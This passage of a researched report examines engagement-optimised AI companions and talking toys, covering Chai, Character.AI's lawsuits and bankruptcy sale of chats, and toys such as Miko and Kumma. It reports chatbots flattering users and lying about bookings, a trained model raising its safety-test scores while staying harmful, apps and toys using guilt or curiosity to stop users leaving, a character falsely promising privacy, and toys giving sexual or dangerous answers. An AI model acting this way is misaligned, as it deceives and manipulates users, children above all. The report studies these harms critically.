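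The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no effect. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk customers out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the model trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original. An inspector posing as a sensible adult would probably have missed the problem too.

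No real person took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their scenarios, in which users act on harmful advice and then enjoy the result, is unrealistic. They reply that the finding requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, which seems plausible to me for any product with millions of users.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

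OpenAI released and then withdrew the ChatGPT update, which had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Half a billion people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

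OpenAI already had written guidelines that its models should not be sycophantic, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to have deployed a model whose goals differed so much from the ones it wanted. OpenAI has since promised that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when users like the model. A toy maker's published principles are likewise weak evidence of how its toy behaves unless somebody tests the toy against them and is willing to delay the product if it fails.

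Flattery also comes from sources other than user feedback, and these may matter more. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through three families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Most of it appeared during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. Training a model to sound warm can also contribute. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained this way gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user had stated a belief about the answer.

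Given these findings, a plush rabbit's flattery is poor evidence that it has a hidden goal of increasing engagement. Engagement training can still cause harm, since the Williams experiment began with a well-behaved model that became harmful after training on user feedback. The rabbit's maker may also have a reason to leave the flattery in. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users trusted sycophantic models more, and that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did.

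### From Chai's users to children

None of these experiments measured how children respond. Chai and Meta reported results for their users as a whole. Weak age checks make it likely that some of Chai's users were minors, but their results can't be separated from the averages.

The technique would transfer easily to toys. On the trend Irvine and colleagues fitted, 62,000 labelled replies were enough to lengthen conversations by about 4%. A toy maker with 1,000 active child users, each exchanging 60 remarks a day with the toy, would collect that many in just over a day. Generating several candidate replies to every remark would raise the maker's costs, and the delay might annoy a child waiting for a spoken answer more than an adult reading text.

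The labels would be less reliable, because a child often stops talking for reasons unrelated to the last reply, such as dinner or a flat battery. The company can compensate for random interruptions by collecting more data, but other interruptions follow a pattern. If talk of pyjamas and toothbrushes usually comes just before the toy goes quiet for the night, replies that mention them will get low scores, and the toy will become less likely to remind a child that it is bedtime.

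Williams and colleagues' result suggests a different risk for apps that adults and children share. A child's spelling, school stories and favourite games reveal her age, much as the background text revealed which users were vulnerable. Whether children reward flattery more readily than adults is an open question, but if they do, training on everyone's feedback could produce a chatbot that flatters mainly children. Recognising flattery may not protect them. In focus groups described in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants who noticed a chatbot's overt sycophancy still felt drawn in by it.

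Chai's results may not carry over directly to children, mainly because parents can take a toy away or stop paying for it. This protection is weaker on a phone, where a teenager can use an app her parents have never heard of. No toy maker has published an experiment like Chai's, so the case for expecting the same effect in children rests on how the method works.

### Do people return to what they value?

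Chai's defence is that people talk longer to a better chatbot. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page claims that monetisation and engagement rise "only by making the AI better". Long use can be a sign of quality, as when people stay up late to finish a good novel, so it isn't by itself a reason to make a chatbot less engaging.

Some of the evidence supports this. The reward model that brought many more users back while barely lengthening their conversations had learned to avoid replies that people rejected, which is an improvement by almost any standard. Users also talked less when replies were slow, and Meta's overtrained version 12 lost engagement. A chatbot that bores or irritates people will lose them, so engagement is partly a measure of quality.

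But the same number rises when people feel unable to stop. Part of the problem is that a click or another message arrives within minutes, while harm may take weeks to appear. For this reason, *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, objects to short-term approval as a training target.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and the two can diverge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether they did in a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, which meant expressing emotion, talking about itself and showing an interest in its bond with the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every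 weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, sadness at the end of conversations grew, and faster among people talking to the relationship-seeking versions. These people did not find their chatbot more helpful, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

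That pattern is what early compulsion would look like, but the evidence is not conclusive. The differences were modest. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are also sad to lose things that are good for them. The researchers assigned adults to a chatbot, so the results may not hold for a child who chose her own bear.

An operator could gather better evidence from its own users. It could ask a random sample, the day after a long conversation, whether they were glad to have spent the time that way. It could also offer half of them a daily limit that is easy to set and see how many chose one, since people seldom ration things they are happy with. If time in the app fell and satisfaction didn't, the lost time was worth little to the users. The operator would need to analyze its heaviest users separately, because an average can hide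 their results. With children, it would also need to know about sleep, schoolwork and time with friends, and a young child's own answers would not be enough. Chai already had much of what such a study requires. It followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, and could have asked some of them on the last day how they felt about the app.

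## Character.AI: teenage users, goodbye messages and chat records

Character.AI, like Chai, lets users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. The characters have played friends, therapists, doctors and lovers. Former Google researchers founded Character Technologies, which runs the app, in 2021, and by January 2026 the app had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General (2026). Several families have sued the company over harm to their children. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, and its users' private conversations were among the assets buyers could bid for.

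### Teenage users and advertising income

Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, but heavy or emotional use is less common. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that 52% of teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey used one regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. Yanes also cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Neither survey was about Character.AI alone.

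The best figure for how many Character.AI users are minors comes from the bankruptcy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, about a tenth, belong to users registered as minors. The true share may well be higher, since a 15-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth counts as an adult.

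The company's $9.99 subscription mostly bought convenience. According to a petition by the Pennsylvania Department of State, it gave priority access, shortened the delays in the app's "slow mode" and let subscribers skip waiting rooms. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, while computing took 45% of costs. For the company to break even at unchanged costs, advertising would have had to bring in $10.5 million a month, more than four times as much. Since extra conversations also added computing costs, the company had a strong reason to show more advertisements in each one. The figures don't show that anyone changed what the characters said to sell more advertising.

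### What families and states alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother sued later that year, blaming the product's design, including characters that passed themselves off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that other families followed, and that the company settled the cases early in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. The cases ended without a verdict, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death or any of the other harms.

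The company's main legal defence was that the First Amendment protects its characters' messages as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Florida case declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the suit go ahead. The company also tried to move disputes into private arbitration. A parent testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company had threatened years of appeals unless the family agreed to arbitrate, and had then refused to take part once they filed. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the tactic would also have kept evidence about the product's design out of public view.

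States have since brought their own cases. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Kentucky alleges that the app's human-like design elicits emotional attachment and that weak safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm. Pennsylvania's petition concerns characters that allegedly claim to be health care professionals.

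Late in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called its steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. In 2026 it added mental health resources for users who mention self-harm and began monitoring conversations more closely. A company can withdraw a feature out of caution, so the restriction is not an admission that the feature did harm. It was a real sacrifice for a business that needed people to use its product more. But it could protect only those teenagers the company recognised as under 18, and it left their old conversations on the company's servers.

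### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The conversations quoted in a lawsuit may be the worst a family found, so they don't show how often a chatbot behaves that way. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School study by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, measured how often companion apps try to keep a user who wants to leave. It tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish.

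They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest, so the heaviest users give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

In the test, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations, for a total of 1,200 farewells. In their abstract, they call these "real farewells", although no human user was leaving. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics.

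PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average was 37.4%, and De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was much larger than the team had anticipated. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics and had no advertisements or paid extras at the time.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults, aged 42 on average, chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

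| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restrains the user ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
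| Protests that it is too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tested tactics kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. The most effective was a hint such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper reports that such replies raised engagement by up to 14 times (the published averages for messages give nearly 16). This multiple is large partly because people who got a neutral farewell wrote hardly anything more. People who got the hint stayed 82 seconds longer and sent about three more messages. That is a small effect for one evening, but an app could use the tactic every evening, and nobody has measured how quickly people learn to ignore it.

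People stayed because the hint made them curious, or because the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, in which 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not need an established relationship.

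Some tactics would lose a company goodwill. Restraint raised people's intention to stop using the fictional app from 46 to 74 and their intention to speak badly of it from 35 to 67. It also raised their average agreement that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 37. The hint raised none of these ratings significantly, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that watched only its cancellations and complaints would therefore have reason to drop the needy replies and keep the hints at secrets. However, people's ratings of an imaginary app may not predict what they would do with one they had used for months.

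The study does not establish that any company designed these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. The most common tactic in the apps, protesting that the user was leaving too soon, was one of the least effective, and hints made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. If the companies had been tuning their farewells to hold users, one would expect more hints. Chai, which is known to have trained its chatbot to prolong conversation, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used the tactics. Character.AI's users write its characters, so a possessive goodbye there may come from a character that somebody wrote to be possessive.

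All the human participants were adults, and the researchers name adolescents as a subject for later work. There are reasons to expect a stronger effect on children, who may find a secret harder to resist and whose parents have taught them not to walk off while somebody is talking. No experiment has tested this prediction.

### The bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts, and often sell its assets, under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in a court application, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

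The company offered its assets in two packages. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, and the company says this deal gives Disney no access to user data. The other package contains the app, its AI models, the user accounts, the advertising data and the chats, according to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the second package, $10 million in cash. The company had existed for one day when Character Technologies selected it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not restrict how it could use or pass on the records. The deal also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, according to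 *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, saying it would hand over users' chats, their IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Oregon's announcement, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), adds that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

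### What the company had promised

Much of the dispute is about the company's privacy policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the attorneys general quote the company as telling users in the policy that it does not sell personal information. The company argues that the same policy permits it to transfer user data in a sale like this one. Both could be right about the wording, because a company can promise not to sell data to brokers and still reserve the right to pass its records to whoever buys the business. A teenager who read the promise would probably not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of sale.

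Some characters promised much more privacy. When consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the exchange from a court filing by the states. The promise was false even when it was made, because the company stored the chats, but a teenager is more likely to have relied on it than on the privacy policy.

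The policy's wording matters under the US Bankruptcy Code. If a sale of personal information would break the bankrupt company's privacy policy, the court can approve it only after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The official who oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. On 30 October the judge did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

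In late November the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that it reveal its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The announcement says the buyer will keep the app running and receive adult users' chat histories, but not the accounts or associated data of under-18 users. As of 5 December 2026, the court had approved neither this sale nor Disney's licence, and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

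### Which records count as a child's

If the court holds the company to its statement about minors, the states will have won a lot. The final bid was more than three times the opening one, so excluding the minors' accounts evidently did not prevent a sale.

The statement still leaves out some data from minors. It covers "accounts of under-18 users", but someone who confided in a character at 16 may be 19 now, with an adult's account and the same chat history. The states' objection is broader and includes chats that users created when they were minors. The company's wording would also exclude teenagers who registered as adults. It might not cover what the AI models learned from minors' conversations, and the models are part of the sale. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether the company had a right to the data. The company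 does not say in the announcement whether it will delete the records it holds back.

None of this shows that Smirks and Pangs intends to misuse anything, and it has committed to maintaining the app's privacy standards. But users accepted one company's promise and may now have to rely on another's. The same could happen with recordings from a talking toy, whose maker may be a much smaller business. A legal limit on selling children's data, such as the one in California's Adam's Law, gives a state something firmer to enforce than a privacy policy. Deleting chats promptly would protect users more, because a buyer cannot acquire chats that no longer exist. Character Technologies could have considered deleting minors' chats when it closed open-ended chat to them in late 2025, although a company facing lawsuits generally has to preserve evidence, and some of those chats were evidence.

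## AI toys: Miko, Curio, FoloToy and Bondu

Chai and Character.AI reach teenagers through their phones. Miko, Curio, FoloToy and Bondu make robot and plush animal companions for younger children, and have to persuade parents first. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) cites an estimate that companies sold 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025.

### From a child's voice to the toy's answer

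Murray and colleagues bought four toys for PIRG's November 2025 safety survey. Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face. Grok is a plush rocket from Curio, unrelated to xAI's Grok chatbot. Kumma is a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to be tested.

The other three send a transcript of the child's speech to a general language model, which is instructed to reply as a character. Filters are meant to catch anything unsuitable before the toy speaks. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model on a website. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive a child's information. Miko did not name a model on the robot's box or product page, but a Google case study implies that Gemini helps filter what Miko's robots say.

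Parents can write some of the toys' instructions. Curio's app accepts a "custom prompt" that influences the toy's knowledge, personality and interests, and FoloToy lets parents write the bear's opening line. Each company writes the rest, including anything about friendship or goodbyes, and parents do not see it.

The three toys differed more in how they listened, what they cost and what they told parents. The table shows what PIRG found in late 2025.

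| | Miko 3 | Curio's Grok | FoloToy's Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $199 | $99 | $99 |
| Subscription | $14.99 a month or $99 a year | Planned | $4.90 a month, on its way |
| When it records | After "Hey Miko", until ten seconds after the child stops talking | Whenever it is on | While the child presses its paw |
| What parents can see | Total time and types of activity | Full transcripts | Nothing |
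| Who else may receive data, according to the company | Several kinds of partner, none by name | Four companies, by name | No information |

Grok's constant listening surprised the researchers. It joined in conversations nearby and once gave its opinion of another toy.

### Adult models in children's toys

Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and that Anthropic bars everyone under 18. Toy makers get access to the same models by paying as developers, and OpenAI's usage policies then make them responsible for keeping minors safe. OpenAI also told PIRG that it does not allow anyone under 13 to use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with their use in a talking teddy bear.

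For a March 2026 report, PIRG tested what AI providers ask of new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether PIRG planned to build a product for minors. PIRG evidently got access anyway, because NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that it built a chatbot that acted as a child's teddy bear on each of Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. PIRG did not sell the bears, so the test doesn't show whether a provider would have noticed children talking to them. OpenAI says it monitors developers' use of its models and runs automatic classifiers to protect minors.

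Mattel, a large toy company, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that the partnership's first products will not be for children under 13.

### Saying goodbye to a toy

PIRG's researchers told each toy that they had to leave. All three sometimes accepted this. Grok said "Catch you later, space explorer", and Kumma reminded a researcher that it would be there to talk. At other times, Grok and Miko 3 tried to keep the researchers from leaving. Grok answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer. How about we do something fun together instead?" When a researcher asked Miko for permission to go, the robot looked scared, put its hands to its face and rocked from side to side as if shaking its head. It told another researcher that it "would feel very sad if you went away".

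A toy doesn't need persistent memory to express sadness or tell a child that she means a lot to it. Outside a special chat mode, Miko seemed to forget each exchange as soon as it ended. When one researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and then immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer.

PIRG quotes these replies without counting them, so there is no figure for toys comparable to the Harvard study's 26.5% for Character.AI. Adults in the Harvard experiments were more inclined to stop using an app after a needy farewell, but a five-year-old can't cancel a subscription. Her parents can, but Miko's app doesn't show them transcripts, and they may never hear what the robot says when she leaves the room.

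Miko's oddest response was to start a nursery-rhyme video when a researcher said "I want to play with my friends". PIRG could not tell whether the company intended this to draw children back, but a misunderstanding seems more likely to me. When one of Common Sense Media's testers told a Miko 3 that their favourite song was by Eminem, it played "Mary Had a Little Lamb", and it resumed the song both times the tester pressed stop. Software that responds to words like "play" and "song" by playing something from its music library would explain both incidents. A video started by mistake could still have the same effect on a child whose friends are waiting as one meant to draw them back.

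### Gems, Disney Stories and a time limit

Miko 3 also rewarded children for coming back. Each day they played, it gave them a "Daily Bonus" of gems that they could exchange for stickers. A scrolling list showed the stickers they had not yet unlocked, greyed out, with the number of gems each one required. Neither Grok nor Kumma had a reward system.

After each exchange, Miko's screen suggested four questions or activities. The fourth was sometimes a request for content that only subscribers could open, such as "Please open Disney Stories" or "Please open Barbie Vlogger". Miko displayed these suggestions whether or not the family subscribed. A child who picks one is asking for a product in words the company wrote. PIRG predicted that a child frustrated by the locked content would ask a parent to subscribe, but its testers were adults, so it did not observe this. The suggestions are still the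 clearest case in any of these tests of a toy promoting a purchase to its user. Twelve monthly payments come to about $180, almost the price of a second robot.

Miko also advertised screen-time limits as a benefit of its subscription. PIRG bought a subscription, set a daily limit of 30 minutes and turned on break reminders every 15 minutes. The robot did not stop at the limit or give any reminders. According to a note in the app, the limits applied only to "Kids Zone", a part of the phone app. The app's weekly report also undercounted use, showing 19 minutes in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. These could be ordinary software faults, but a parent who trusted the limit and the report would have no reason to check how long the child was playing.

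In January 2026, Common Sense Media assessed Miko 3 and two plush toys, Curio's Grem and Bondu. It found that some of the toys would not work until a parent entered a credit card number to start a free trial, and gave Bondu as an example. It also criticised the free limit of 30 hours a month. That is about an hour a day, so most families would probably never reach it. The limit would affect the children who used the toy most and would miss it most.

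### Claims of friendship

Every toy that PIRG switched on introduced itself as a friend of some kind. Kumma called itself "your best AI friend", and Grok called itself a "cheeky rocket buddy". Robot MINI called the researcher "my buddy" in the only line it spoke. Miko's box contained a card addressed to "Dear best buddy".

Common Sense Media's researchers used child accounts to test the toys with set questions and free play. When one tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked their talks as much as the tester did, it answered, "Not as much as I like you." When another asked whether they could talk all night, it said, "Of course." Bondu responded to a concern about overuse by insisting, "I'm real as your friend." The researchers conclude that companies deliberately use such talk, along with the child's name and memories of earlier conversations, to increase engagement. Some of this is certainly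 deliberate, such as the wording of the card in the box. The motive is harder to establish because none of the four companies has published engagement targets or the prompts behind its characters.

University of Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, another Curio soft toy, at children's centres in London, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. For the project, which concerns children up to the age of five, they also surveyed early-years educators and held discussions with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities.

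The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it that they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might simply reflect their vivid imaginations. Gabbo often answered the children badly. When a three-year-old told it about feeling sad, it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested carrying on with the fun. When a child offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to listen.

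When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it said, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." This sounds like a safety rule written for adults. If it was, an attempt to discourage attachment produced a reply that could hurt a child and explained nothing to her. By contrast, when a Common Sense Media tester told Grem, from the same company, that they could trust it with their thoughts, it promised to be always available. It is therefore hard to infer a maker's policy on friendship from a few quotations. Goodacre and her colleague Jenny Gibson recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and testing toys with children before release.

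### Unsuitable answers and the withdrawal of Kumma

Most of the publicity has been about sexual and dangerous answers. Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and raised new ones itself in conversations of up to an hour. It also explained how to light a match when running a model from the French company Mistral. Miko 3 suggested a roof or a window to a tester with a stated age of 8 who wanted more places to jump from. Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' outputs in its assessment unsuitable for children. It contrasts this with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark. The two figures measure different things, because the testers deliberately asked about risky subjects. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, a child would have a 96% chance of hearing at least one within ten replies. Parents miss some remarks, and a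 third of them were unsure, but the rate in ordinary play is probably much lower than 27%.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings about Kumma, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy, which made Kumma and sold it on its own website, then suspended sales of all its AI toys, as the U.S. PIRG Education Fund announced on 25 November. The National (2025) reports that the company changed the toy after an internal safety audit. Kumma was on sale again by 12 December, and PIRG found that it no longer talked about sexual kinks or how to light matches.

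A model provider can evidently force a toy maker to act within days, but it is less clear whether it can keep a company from using its models. By March 2026 FoloToy was claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, or it may have opened a new account under another name.

Better filters also leave the toys' commercial design unchanged. A toy that avoids dangerous subjects such as matches can still tell a child that it misses her. PIRG argued that companies should not sell these toys as emotional companions at all, however well the toys avoid adult subjects.

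### Open access to conversations

Security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to Bondu's web console and read children's conversations with their toys. The console held about 50,000 chat transcripts, from virtually every child who had used a Bondu toy, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). It also showed names, birth dates, family details and the children's preferences.

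Thacker published an account on 29 January 2026. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that Bondu had closed the console quickly after hearing from the researchers, and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had misused it. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Hassan letter to bondu* also addresses staff access to the chats, quoting an explanation that the whole team "shares customer support work, so they all had access".

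Staff of Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the network traffic between a Miko 3 and the company's servers. According to the letter from Senator Blackburn's office, they found that Miko had left what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies open to the public. Anyone could download thousands of them, possibly tens of thousands. The files contained the robot's voice and not the children's, but a reply can reveal what a child has said. The replies often included names and details of conversations, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Miko took the files down after receiving the letter.

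Both incidents show how much data the companies had stored, but neither shows that a company sold the data or used it for advertising. Bondu's records of each child's preferences, birth date and family details are close to what an advertiser would want in a profile.

Miko's privacy policy allows the company to share information with advertising partners and to keep biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. It also describes collecting information about a user's "emotional states". PIRG did not establish which information each partner receives, or whether advertisers receive anything a child has said. Curio says it deletes recordings promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days unless parents delete them sooner. PIRG could not find privacy terms covering Kumma, and FoloToy did not ask for a parent's consent before the bear started talking.

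### The makers' case

Miko denies that it wants children to depend on its robots. Its senior vice president of growth, Ritvik Sharma, said that Miko encourages children to interact more with friends and family and that it's "not made for them to feel attached to the device only". By saying "only", he concedes some attachment. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, which quotes him, also quotes the company's website slogan: "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." In PIRG's test, the robot did not encourage anyone who wanted to play with friends.

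Curio responded to an assessment of the risks of AI toys by saying it supports clearer standards for the industry, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). Bondu and Miko did not respond to the assessment when Klein (2026) reported on it in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*.

The makers' strongest argument is that talking toys might help children learn. Most parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary-school English lessons for speakers of other languages. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find reading easier with a social robot, although they still have to learn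 to read in front of people.

*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases and found seven relevant studies of toys for children aged five and under. The studies contained little or no evidence about effects on education, development, mental health or privacy. Spichak reports that all seven dated from 2019 to 2022, before current language models were common in toys, so they are not evidence about the toys now on sale. Common Sense Media found that, when the voice recognition worked, the toys could prompt children's questions, make up stories around their interests and handle simple requests. It also found that they gave wrong answers with confidence. Bondu, for example, got a question about the elements in the Milky Way wrong.

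Even if the toys do teach, they may not need to act as friends to do so. Many of Miko 3's games and activities, including educational ones, do not use its chatbot, so a child could play them on a robot that never claimed to be sad. However, the anxious reader in Suskind's example may benefit from company as well as practice. Even so, a robot can be patient with a child while she reads and still let her leave when she has finished.

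### Commercial fears without a documented case

Testers have seen toys discourage users from leaving, reward daily play, suggest paid content and try to bring back a child whose account had gone inactive. They have not documented a generative toy covertly promoting a product in conversation, as the Cayla doll did with scripted lines about Disney. Miko's suggestions of Disney and Barbie content come closest, but they appear openly on a screen and lead to the company's own subscription.

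PIRG and Common Sense Media could easily have missed covert promotion when they tested AI toys. PIRG's November test covered unsuitable content, addictive design, privacy and parental controls. Common Sense Media assessed technical performance, content, development, privacy and attachment. Neither describes a systematic test of what a toy says when a child asks which film to watch or what to want for her birthday.

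A generative toy can present someone else's preference as its own. According to Spichak, the toy Miiloo runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* found that Miiloo presented Beijing's position on Taiwan as fact. The view may have come with the model, without the toy's maker, Miriat, asking for it. A preference for a film or a brand of cereal could reach a toy in the same way, and a small toy company might not know about it.

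Fairplay's November 2025 advisory, *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, also warns that makers may sell family data to brokers, and that children may be shown marketing based on what they confide, through the toy or other apps. It gives no case of an AI toy maker doing either. The Miko 3 that PIRG tested would have been poor at personalised selling, since it failed to retain a favourite colour even briefly. Bondu's stored chats would have supported much better sales pitches, but nobody has shown that the company made any.

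There is no public evidence that any of the four makers trained a model to lengthen play, as Chai did with its app. Miko's goodbyes could come from such training, but they could equally come from a prompt that tells a model to be a loving best friend.

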